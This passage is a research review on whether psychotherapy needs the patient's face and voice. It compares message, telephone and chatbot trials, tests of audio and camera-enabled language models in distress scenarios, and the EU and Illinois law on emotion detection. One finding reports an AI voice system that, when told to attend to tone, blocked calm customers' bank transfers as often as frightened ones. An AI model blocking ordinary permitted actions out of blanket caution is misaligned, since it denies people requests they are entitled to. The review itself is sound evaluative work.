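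The alliance ratings are the best evidence that something was missing. In week 4, responders rated the alliance about equally whether they had only written to their therapist or had used video. Among patients who weren't improving, those who had only written rated it about half a standard deviation lower than those who had used video. By week 10, when these patients had all used both formats, the gap had narrowed to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Pullmann and colleagues think this supports the idea that video builds a stronger alliance, and suggest that therapists who work by message might try an early video session.

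About seven in ten patients in each group were non-responders, so the message group as a whole rated the alliance roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower in week 4. If the correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome is entirely due to the alliance helping people recover, message patients should end up about 0.11 standard deviations worse off (0.4 × 0.28). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.20 reliably, but it could easily have missed one of 0.11. Message patients scored 0.09 standard deviations better in week 5. Either the weaker alliance did no harm in that time or something else, such as more frequent contact, made up for it.

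Talkspace's registry entry for the trial, *Message-Based Psychotherapy and Digital Treatment Sequences for Depression*, describes a partnership between the company and the University of Washington. The National Institute of Mental Health funded the work with a small-business grant. Talkspace provided the platform, checked the therapists' credentials and has an interest in showing that therapy by message works. Most American insurers don't pay for it, and the university's press release, UW Medicine's *Texts as effective as live video for depression therapy*, calls for them to do so. However, the researchers reported that their own prediction had failed.

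The trial also had no untreated group. About 31% of patients were in remission after 12 weeks, and around 23% of people with untreated depression recover within three months. If much of the improvement would have happened without treatment, two formats can have similar results even when one is more effective.

### Smaller trials of written therapy

The first trial on the same platform, *Comparing Message-Based Psychotherapy to Once-Weekly, Video-Based Psychotherapy for Moderate Depression* (Song, 2023), was much smaller. In it, 46 people exchanged messages with a therapist who replied daily, and 37 had a weekly 45-minute video call. Depression scores fell by 7.0 points with messages and 6.2 with video. The researchers had decided in advance to count messages as no worse if the data ruled out a disadvantage of more than 0.44 standard deviations. The lower end of the interval was −0.43, so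 messages only just met this standard.

Six months after treatment began, the video group had kept more of its improvement than the message group (7.6 points against 5.7). The difference was not significant, but with so few patients the confidence interval extended to −0.91, which would be a large disadvantage for messages.

Areán, Pullmann and colleagues (2024) reported the second trial, which had 215 patients. Those who started on messages stayed in contact with their therapists for 7.8 weeks on average, compared with 4.9 weeks for those who started on video, and both groups improved at similar rates. Patients in both smaller trials could send voice messages, and those in the first could also send video, so some therapists probably heard their patients. The report on the 850-patient trial describes the messages as text or email, so that trial is the better test of words alone.

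All three trials involved Talkspace and many of the same researchers. The evidence on written therapy from elsewhere is thinner and more mixed. *Predictors of Disengagement and Symptom Improvement Among Adults With Depression* (Darnell, Pullmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swedish trial of eight weeks of therapy by email. Patients improved and 96% finished, but after six months they were no better off than people who had used a guided self-help programme or waited for treatment.

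### Therapy by telephone

In telephone therapy, patient and therapist can hear but not see each other. *Is Telephone CBT as Effective as Face-to-Face CBT?* (American Family Physician, 2013) summarises the best-known trial, in which the psychologist David Mohr and colleagues assigned 325 Chicago patients with major depression to cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone or in person. Both groups had 18 sessions of 45 minutes with the same psychologists, who followed the same protocol. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between messaging and video, where the schedule changes along with the medium.

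Fewer patients dropped out of telephone therapy than face-to-face therapy (21% against 33%), including before the fifth session (4% against 13%). At the end of treatment, 27% of each group were in full remission. Six months later, the telephone patients were still much better than when they had started, but they scored about three points higher on a depression scale than the face-to-face patients. Mohr told PsyPost, in *Therapists phone it in and keep more patients*, that the gap was "of questionable clinical significance" but might mean that some people are at risk of getting worse after telephone therapy.

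The researchers suggested two explanations. The telephone may have kept patients in treatment who would otherwise have left, and such patients may be more likely to relapse. Or travelling to sessions and sitting with another person may build some resilience. The patients' view of the relationship doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Therapeutic Alliance in Face-to-Face and Telephone-Administered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Stiles-Shields, Kwasny and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference in how the two groups, or their therapists, rated the alliance. These ratings predicted depression at the end of treatment but not afterwards.

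Other telephone studies have mostly found similar results for the alliance. Irvine, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Are there interactional differences between telephone and face-to-face psychological therapy?*, reviewed 15 comparisons and could combine alliance ratings from five. Ratings were 0.16 standard deviations higher by telephone, a small difference that could be chance. The consistent difference was that telephone sessions were shorter. In one trial, they averaged 42.5 minutes, compared with 50.4 for face-to-face sessions. In an English mental health service, telephone patients had about a third less contact time over their treatment. Many of the studies used students or other volunteers, and several did not assign people at random.

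*Innovative moments in low-intensity, telephone-based cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* cites a meta-analysis of 12 trials that found a dropout rate of 7.6% for telephone therapy, well below the 21% in the Chicago trial. The meta-analysis also found that telephone therapy had a small advantage of 0.26 standard deviations over usual care or minimal treatment.

### Chatbots that receive only typed words

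The comparisons with text chatbots are weaker, because the control group usually gets nothing. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on evidence-based therapy methods, with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The treatment group used the app for four weeks while some participants stayed on a waiting list, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the college's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

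Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. Dartmouth's later *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average falls of 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any change that would have happened without the chatbot. Users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, but people may feel worse because they know they are waiting.

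Other chatbot trials have had weaker results. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires only. The therapy group did best on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a trial that found no benefit for women around the time of birth. A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found short-term reductions in depression in all the studies but mixed results for anxiety.

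None of these trials compared a text chatbot with the same chatbot plus a microphone or camera. They can show that typed conversation sometimes helps, but not how much more a chatbot could help if it also heard or saw the user.

Researchers have also scored chatbot sessions on a scale made for human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot did very well on empathy but had trouble adapting cognitive behavioural techniques to the individual. In a typed session, raters can judge empathy only from the wording, which is what language models do best. Adapting a technique is harder because it depends on noticing that the patient is confused or only going along with it. A therapist may see this in the patient's face, but it often shows in the words too, so the lack of face and voice probably explains only part of the chatbot's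 difficulty.

Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, imagines a chatbot that accompanies patients through exposure exercises, in which they face something they fear. Hughes (2026) describes this plan in *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* and notes that Therabot is still available only in research studies. If a patient on a high balcony shut his eyes, a therapist standing next to him could see it, but a text chatbot would receive that information only if he typed it.

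### What patients and therapists report

Therabot's users rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on average, which the researchers consider comparable to outpatient therapy. Users also said they could trust it and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Song's patients rated their alliance with human therapists at 3.27 when they wrote messages and 3.42 when they met by video. The chatbot's higher score doesn't mean that it formed a better relationship, because the two groups were made up of different people and Therabot's users had volunteered after seeing an advertisement.

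The alliance questionnaire has no questions about whether users minded that the chatbot couldn't see them, or whether there were things they never managed to type. High ratings are therefore good evidence that people can feel supported by text, but they reveal little about what the chatbot missed.

Being unseen is an advantage for some people. In one of the older experiments that Irvine and colleagues review, introverted students talked more about their feelings by telephone than face to face, while extroverted students did the opposite. In *Older Adults’ Experiences of Telephone-Delivered Behavioral Activation with Mental Imagery*, patients who had received telephone therapy found it similar to meeting in person but not the same. Among responders in the 850-patient trial, 97% of the video group would recommend their treatment, compared with 88% of the message group.

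Therapists are more doubtful than patients. In *Experiences of Psychotherapists With Remote Psychotherapy During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 1,015 therapists rated telephone therapy an average of 50 out of 100 for how comparable it was to meeting in person. In *Provision of Psychotherapy One Year after the Beginning of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 64 therapists using several formats felt they understood patients better by internet, or in person with face masks, than by telephone. But therapists' sense of how well they understand a patient may not be accurate. In a small 1973 experiment, counsellors complained that on the telephone "part of the person was missing", while outside raters found them equally empathic in both settings.

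### What similar averages can hide

Therapy by message removes the face and voice but gives patients more contact, more flexibility and a written record. Equal results could mean that nothing was lost, or that these gains made up for the loss. Telephone therapy is also more convenient, as its lower dropout rates show.

An average can also hide large differences between individuals. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 users of a chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI. The study had no control group. Depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, a large improvement, but the researchers classed 57% of users as being on a non-responding path.

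Rare harms are even harder to find. If two of the 423 message patients each got worse by 10 points on the PHQ-9 because nobody could see the state they were in, the group's average would rise by only 0.05 points. That is too small to notice when the standard error in week 5 was 0.30. Areán and colleagues reported no adverse events among their 215 patients, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

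The trials also left out many of the patients for whom the lack of face and voice matters most. Pullmann and colleagues excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, and Mohr's team excluded those with bipolar disorder, psychosis, dementia or significant suicidality. The exclusions were reasonable, but they leave open whether a therapist needs to see a patient who is in danger and denies it. In the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and could do so only because something in the messages alerted them.

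People who sign up for therapy by message are probably better than most at putting feelings into words. More than half of the 850 patients had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported difficulty with messages or video. Someone who shows distress mainly by going quiet would get little out of therapy conducted in writing.

### The case that words are enough

Even so, many patients may not need a therapist who can see or hear them. If nonverbal cues were essential for treating depression, therapists who had only text should have done noticeably worse, and over five weeks they didn't. Much of cognitive behavioural therapy consists of explaining ideas, setting tasks and discussing how they went, all of which people can do in writing.

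Patients and therapists also adapt to the medium. Guides for telephone therapists advise them to put into words the empathy they would otherwise show with a nod. In a randomised experiment with 80 adults, patients took a more active part in therapy by video or audio than face to face, perhaps, the researchers suggested, because they were making more effort to communicate. Typed words also reveal how ill people are. Slingshot's chatbot had no access to users' questionnaires, but it gave more clinical content to those with more severe symptoms.

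Therapy may therefore work without nonverbal cues for adults with moderate depression who are willing to write and are not in immediate danger. The main doubt is how long the benefit lasts. In both trials that followed patients for about six months after the start or end of treatment, those who had seen their therapist were doing better, although the difference was significant only in the telephone trial. The 850-patient trial lasted only 12 weeks.

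### Why a message is not a transcript

These results support therapy by text, but they don't show that a model can understand a spoken session from its transcript. Someone writing a message knows that the reader will have only the words, and can reread it, correct it and add what is missing. For example, a patient might write to her therapist, "Lunch at Mum's was ok. Actually no, I cried in the car afterwards." In a video session, she might say "It was okay" with tears in her eyes and see from the therapist's face that she doesn't need to explain, but the transcript would include only her words.

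The therapist in the message group has read everything the patient sent, and a model that analyses the messages later has the same evidence, apart from details such as when each one arrived. A model that analyses a transcript of the video session has less evidence than the therapist had. The patient did not try to make up for the difference, because she did not know that anyone would rely on her words alone. The transcript may also contain errors and phrases invented by the speech recogniser, which typed messages do not.

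If a message seems too short, the therapist can also write back to ask for more, whereas a model reading a finished transcript can only guess what the client left out. A text chatbot can ask too, if it recognises when it should.

With the patients' consent, researchers could record the video group's calls in a trial like Pullmann and colleagues', give some clinicians the recordings and others only the transcripts, and ask both sets of clinicians to predict which patients would be worse a month later. If the clinicians with only transcripts predicted as well as those with recordings, that would be much better evidence for transcript-only models than the finding that patients can be treated by message.

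## AI systems that receive the voice or the face

A recording gives a model cues that a transcript leaves out, such as a patient's flat voice. Many systems already take in sound, and some also take in pictures of the user's face. But a model can receive a cue, and even describe it correctly when asked, without acting any differently because of it.

### A caller in tears who says everything is fine

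In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues tested four commercial systems that hold live spoken conversations on telephone tasks. Two were from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Flash and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus), one was from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2). In one scenario, the system was an emergency dispatcher calling back a number that had just disconnected. The caller cried throughout while saying that it had been an accident and everything was fine. In another, a bank customer authorised a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, which can mean that someone is forcing them. In a third, a person agreed in a mocking tone to volunteer at a food drive.

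A speech synthesiser produced the caller's voice, and another AI model wrote the caller's later lines, which never named the emotion. Each system also handled the same calls with a calm or sincere caller. Five listeners recognised the crying, fear and sarcasm in the opening clips every time.

All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, as they did with the calm one. The researchers then repeated the calls with an instruction to pay close attention to how the caller sounded, and again with an added instruction not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested a problem. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20 across the four systems, that ended in the action appropriate to the caller's voice.

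| Caller | No extra instruction | Told to attend to the voice | Also told not to rely on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying, says nothing is wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frightened, authorises a transfer | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Sarcastic, agrees to volunteer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Instructions helped a lot in one scenario and hardly at all in the others. With the stricter instruction, the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still hung up. With the milder instruction, GPT Realtime 2 stopped the frightened customer's transfer in three of five runs, but it also stopped the calm customer's transfer in three of five, so it had apparently become more cautious in general.

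To test whether the systems could detect the emotion at all, the researchers played each of them the opening clips 20 times and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably recognised all three. Their answers must have come from the voice, because a model that read only the words never answered yes for distress or fear. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did badly, and said the calm caller sounded distressed 15 times out of 20. In a similar test, older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, despite instructions to go by the voice.

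The dispatcher scenario was a little unfair to the systems, since their instructions described the callback as short and routine. No human dispatchers handled the same calls for comparison. Each scenario had only one opening script, and five runs per system is a small sample. A system that did the right thing 45% of the time would still fail all five runs about one time in 20. However, all 20 runs with the crying caller went the same way, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

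The transcripts of these calls would look like polite, sensible conversations, so a clinic that reviewed its voice assistant by reading transcripts would miss this kind of failure.

### Twenty-eight systems and the same words

In September 2026, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reported a much larger test of 28 systems from 11 companies, using 183 short scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and emergency services. In each scenario the words stay the same while the sound changes, and the right action changes with the sound. Mangla based most of the right actions on written rules or established practice in the sector.

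A system might choose differently after hearing a call for reasons unrelated to the voice, for example because noise covered a word. Mangla therefore compared each system with a pipeline that transcribes the call with Whisper and passes the text to a language model:

gain = (system's score from sound − its score from the transcript) − (pipeline's score from sound − its score from the transcript)

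If a system scores 0.50 from the sound and 0.35 from the transcript, while the pipeline scores 0.34 and 0.33, the system's gain is (0.50 − 0.35) − (0.34 − 0.33), or 0.14. The system passes if a gain of that size is unlikely to be chance. Of the 23 systems that could take the test, 11 passed, including only one of the seven commercial live-conversation systems.

On calls with an audible cue, the median system scored 0.34, the same as the pipeline that never receives the sound. Healthcare and telecoms had the lowest scores, with a median of 0.24. All 28 systems relied more on the words than on the sound. When the sound indicated that the caller needed protection, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time, but they took unnecessary protective action on only 12% of ordinary calls. Volunteers who faced the same decisions in an online game made the two mistakes about equally often (18%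 and 21%).

These are some of the calls closest to clinical work, with the results for the four leading systems.

| Call | What the voice adds | Systems that identified it | Systems that did the routine thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks for an appointment | Strain | 0 | 4 |
| A patient asks for an inhaler refill | Breathlessness | 0 | 4 |
| A patient mentions a tight chest | Gasping | 4 | 0 |
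| An older person says "I'm alright, dear" | Slurred speech | 4 | 4 |

The last two calls show a pattern that matters for therapy, because most of what a therapist listens for is quiet. When the leading systems identified acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words 6% of the time, compared with 52% when they identified a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation or tears. Volunteers also acted less on quiet states, but the difference was about half as large.

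On emotional calls, the four leading systems scored 0.33 higher than the pipeline when their instructions included a rule for what to do if the caller sounded a certain way, and no higher when there was no such rule. Giving Gemini 3.7 Flash both the missing rule and a written description of the voice raised its score on the calls that had lacked a rule from 0.40 to 0.83. But the description came from the specification used to produce the voice, so it was more accurate than any real system could count on. When the model had to produce its own description of the caller before acting, its score improved by only 0.03. It tended to understate the caller's emotion, and once described sobbing as "stressed and weary".

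The improvement from stated rules may not carry over well to therapy. An emergency service can write down what to do when a caller sounds frightened, but it is much harder to write a rule for a patient who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, because the right response depends on the patient and on what happened earlier in the session.

Mangla concludes that the leading systems lose most when they move from recognising a cue to deciding what to do. Perfect recognition would have raised their scores by 0.04, and perfect decisions by 0.28. Over all the clips that volunteers answered, the systems recognised cues about as often as the volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79, after correcting for guesses), but they did much worse on the 39 cues that human listeners had checked (0.35 against 0.75). A Gemini model had approved most of the other clips, and two of the four leading systems are Gemini models,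 so the overall figure may overstate how well they recognise cues.

Nearly all the clips used a single synthetic voice, there were only about 20 volunteers, and Mangla distinguished alarm from quiet states after seeing the results. The volunteers also knew they were supposed to base their choice on the voice, which the systems' instructions did not always make clear.

### Where the voice gets lost

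Most audio language models began as text models and were later trained to accept sound. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such models inherit a preference for words. Its test has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion in short recordings. In some recordings, actors say a neutral sentence, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in an angry or sad voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, named the right emotion from the sound in 34.9% of these. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 16.9%.

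Adding a transcript to the sound raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral words biased it towards the answer "neutral". On wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs, no model scored above 22.7%, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.6%. These models date from 2025, and the leading systems in Mangla's test are considerably better at recognising emotion in a voice.

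Audio language models seem to have particular trouble when a speaker's words and voice conflict. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) measured how far the two were in conflict in acted sentences, television dialogue and online monologues, then tested three models on the recordings. For all three kinds of speech, whenever the models received the sound, they made more errors as the conflict increased. Simple classifiers trained on the same measurements of words and voice did not have this problem, so the information was usable and the language models were combining it badly.

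Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, looked for the stage at which this happens. In an audio language model, an encoder usually turns sound into lists of numbers, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The researchers used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. At each stage of four openly available models, they trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the model's internal numbers.

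The classifier did best in the later layers of the encoder, where it was right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. This was true even of Whisper, which outputs only words. But when the researchers asked the three models that can answer questions to describe the speaker's tone, the models were right only 20% to 54% of the time. Qwen2-Audio retained the information but did not use it in its answers. The classifier could still identify the style nearly 80% of the time from the last layer before the output, while the model's own answers were right 20% of the time, and 4% of the time for sad speech.

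Qwen2.5-Omni, which was trained to produce speech as well as text, did best. Producing speech requires information about how speech sounds, whereas a model trained only to write can get most of its training answers right from the words. Koduru and colleagues conclude that the training goal matters more than the design of the model. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on comparing two models that also differ in their projectors, and the recordings came from only four speakers.

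If training is the cause, developers could probably fix much of the problem by training models on pairs of recordings in which the same words call for different responses. Mangla also suggests this, but nobody in these studies tried it.

### A chatbot with a camera

A chatbot for emotional support can receive the user's face through a webcam along with typed messages. In *Using Nonverbal Cues in Empathic Multi-Modal LLM-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the chatbot seem more empathic. They randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The first used only text. The second asked for access to the camera but did not use the pictures. The third sent pictures of the user's face from the last four seconds with each message, and the fourth also reacted to the face when the user stopped typing.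 A separate model turned the pictures into a written description for the chatbot.

Participants had two conversations of five to ten minutes, one about a difficult situation at work or university and one about a difficult encounter with a stranger. Afterwards they rated the chatbot's empathy from 0 to 100.

| Version | Median empathy rating | "Clearly recognized my facial expressions" |
|---|---|---|
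| Text only | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Camera on, pictures ignored | 78.6 | 53.8 |
| Face sent with messages | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Face sent, chatbot also reacts to pauses | 82.2 | 69.2 |

The differences in empathy were not significant. People whose pictures the chatbot ignored gave it 53.8 for recognising their expressions, not significantly below the 61.0 given by people who sent their faces with each message. Only the version that also reacted to pauses scored significantly higher than the one that ignored the pictures. Users may therefore find it hard to tell whether such a system is analysing their faces.

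The chatbot did write differently when it received descriptions of the user's face, using fewer words for negative emotions, making less confident statements and referring more often to what it could see. Schmidmaier and colleagues think this happened because most of the faces were neutral. People typing to a screen have little reason to frown, and the chatbot may have treated a neutral face as a sign of calm. If so, the camera could make a chatbot's replies cooler when someone is typing about something painful.

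The descriptions may also have been inaccurate. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o correctly named the emotion in up to 87% of still photographs, but these were the photographs whose emotion human raters had agreed on most. The live chatbot used the smaller GPT-4o mini with grids of video frames, a combination that was right only 36% to 44% of the time in the preliminary test on short videos. The researchers did not check its descriptions of the participants' faces. The participants were not patients, and they rated their emotional involvement as moderate.

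### Mismatch as a signal

Therapists pay particular attention when a patient's words don't match their voice or face. In *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models that information directly. They collected 164 hours of role-played therapy from YouTube, in 1,441 videos, half of which last less than three minutes.

Software estimated how pleasant (V) and how excited (A) the patient seemed, separately from the voice and the face. The researchers marked a moment as a mismatch, which they call emotional dissonance, if

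max(|V(voice) − V(face)|, |A(voice) − A(face)|) > 0.5

For example, if the software rates excitement at 0.6 in the voice and 0.0 in the face, the difference of 0.6 counts as a mismatch. The formula does not use the words. If a patient says "I'm fine" with a flat voice and a blank face, the formula would not register a mismatch, because the voice and face match.

Four language models wrote the therapist's next reply for 100 videos. They received either the words alone, the words with one of two kinds of emotion estimate, or the words with the phrase "emotional dissonance" placed before the relevant remarks. Five psychologists rated the replies from 1 to 5. In the pooled analysis, each kind of extra information raised empathy ratings by about 0.4 points. The mismatch label did no better than the ordinary estimates, and none of the three made the replies more applicable or thorough.

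The design doesn't show that accurate information about the patient helped the models, because no model received false emotion labels for comparison. A model might write a warmer reply simply because the prompt mentions emotion. In one example, a model with the mismatch label told the patient, "I sense that you're getting a bit emotional". Psychologists may rate a remark like that highly when they read it, but a patient who wasn't feeling emotional might find it odd.

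The psychologists also disagreed with one another. Three of them, with about five years' experience, agreed closely on empathy (kappa of 0.69), and the two with more than 15 years' experience agreed moderately (0.54), but agreement between the two groups was close to chance (about 0.05). GPT-4o's own empathy ratings of the replies correlated with the psychologists' at only 0.16, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that use AI judges for this kind of question.

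### Simulated patients for trainees

Trainee therapists could practise noticing nonverbal cues with simulated patients, at no risk to real ones. *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026) generated 2,100 practice sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy in which AI systems played the patient, the trainee and the supervisor. Some sessions used speech and some used text. The supervisor rated the trainee's skill on a standard scale from 0 to 66.

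When Gemini 3.1 Flash Live played both patient and trainee by voice, the trainee averaged 30.0, close to the 31.0 averaged by real therapists learning the treatment in an earlier study. The averages in the other conditions ranged from 41 to 56. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference cannot be attributed to speech alone, because the model and supervisor also changed. Speech made little difference where they ran the same model both ways. The larger Gemma 4 model scored 48.2 with speech and 50.7 with text. No human trainees took part. In every condition the supervisor read only the transcript, so it could not score a trainee's tone of voice.

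A simulated patient that only speaks can't contradict its words with its body, for example by looking at the floor. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) worked on animated characters that can, partly with counsellor training in mind. They distinguish mismatches that strengthen a message (sarcasm), soften it (a friendly face during criticism) or reveal a feeling the speaker wants to hide. A language model given only the sentence to be spoken tended to choose matching gestures, such as a slumped posture for "This was a complete disaster". When it was also given the situation and the relationship between the speakers, it chose suitable mismatches, and observers noticed the intended change in the character's attitude. A trainee could practise with a character that says its homework went well while looking at the door.

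*DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI counsellor on simulated clients, pairing their replies with photographs of facial expressions, some of which deliberately contradicted the words. AI judges scored the counsellor higher than five rivals on all six measures of therapeutic skill. But it also kept records between sessions and used therapy worksheets, so the faces may have contributed nothing. On the bond with the client, it scored slightly lower than one of the text-only rivals (3.71 against 3.77).

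### What a face can show

Facial movements are not a reliable guide to feelings, an older objection that would apply even to a model that made full use of the face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people express the same emotion differently depending on the culture, the situation and the person, and that one movement can go with several emotions. A scowl can mean anger, concentration or confusion. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, has said that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. Marsella, one of the two researchers behind the animated characters, was a co-author.

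Many accuracy figures measure agreement with human raters. When GPT-4o got 87% of photographs right, it matched the emotion labels that raters had given to the faces. The raters didn't know what the people in the photographs had felt, and some of those people were probably acting.

The best-known reply comes from researchers who think the links are real but more complicated than six emotions. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular situations, such as weddings or sports events, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random. But the results are averages over millions of videos, while a therapist wants to know what one patient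 feels at one moment. The software had also learned its labels from human raters.

Software can be useful without naming an emotion. It can report that a patient has smiled less than in previous sessions and leave the therapist to ask why. The models that predict patients' questionnaire scores from video don't need to name emotions either, because a feature only has to correlate with the scores, not represent a particular feeling. Comparing patients with their own earlier sessions also accounts for individual habits, such as scowling when thinking. This seems the most defensible use of the face, but it requires recordings from several sessions, which none of the chatbots described here had.

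### Whose faces and voices

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one did so even when they were smiling equally. In therapy, a mistake like this could make a patient look hostile in the clinical record.

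Voices raise a similar problem. When Bartelds and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 Omni Plus to name speakers' accents, it was right in 13 of 15 runs for an Indian speaker, two for a Nigerian speaker and none for a Mandarin speaker. The test used only one voice per accent, so these differences may come from the particular voices. But a system that processes some accents less accurately may also misjudge whether those speakers sound flat or agitated. Haydarov and colleagues warn that their videos are mostly in English and follow Western forms of therapy, so a model developed on them may misread people from elsewhere.

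Human therapists also misread faces and voices and can be biased, but they can check by asking the patient, while one program may repeat its error with every patient in a clinic. However, a program is easier to test than a therapist, because it can be run on thousands of recordings from different groups, if those recordings exist.

Such recordings are hard to share because a picture of a patient's face can identify the patient. One solution is to keep only measurements of the face. Schmidmaier and colleagues tried replacing each photograph with 52 numbers for features such as a lowered brow, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% to 36%. Part of this loss may come from asking a language model to interpret a list of numbers, and a model trained on such numbers might do better. For the live chatbot, the researchers cropped the pictures to the face and sent them to a different model from the one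 that received the conversation. This limits what each model receives, but the company running both still receives the pictures and the conversation.

Publicly available videos only partly solve the confidentiality problem. Haydarov and colleagues publish links to the videos rather than the videos themselves, and they note that someone who posts a recording online has not necessarily agreed to its use in AI research.

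### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. Since February 2025, it has banned these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble gives therapeutic use as an example of the exception. In other settings, the Act treats them as high-risk and requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight. It also generally requires whoever uses them to tell the people concerned.

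Under this definition, a model that labels a patient as sad from their voice is an emotion recognition system, but one that does so from the transcript is not. The distinction makes sense as a protection for biometric data, but the transcript-only model may well be less accurate. Therapy recordings also show the therapist at work. Software that analysed the therapist's face to help the patient might qualify for the medical exception, but using it to appraise staff would probably be banned.

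Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars licensed professionals from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban applies whatever the source of the information, so it seems to cover a model that estimates sadness from a transcript as well as one that uses a camera. AI may draft treatment plans if a professional reviews and approves them, but the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception.

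The Illinois law does allow AI to prepare session notes and to analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, with a professional reviewing the results. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first consent in writing. It isn't obvious where tracking the progress of someone with depression ends and detecting a mental state begins. Supporters of a strict rule can point out that the evidence that software identifies emotions correctly is weak. But read literally, the rule would also stop a therapist from using software that warned her that a client who said "I'm fine" had sounded close to tears.
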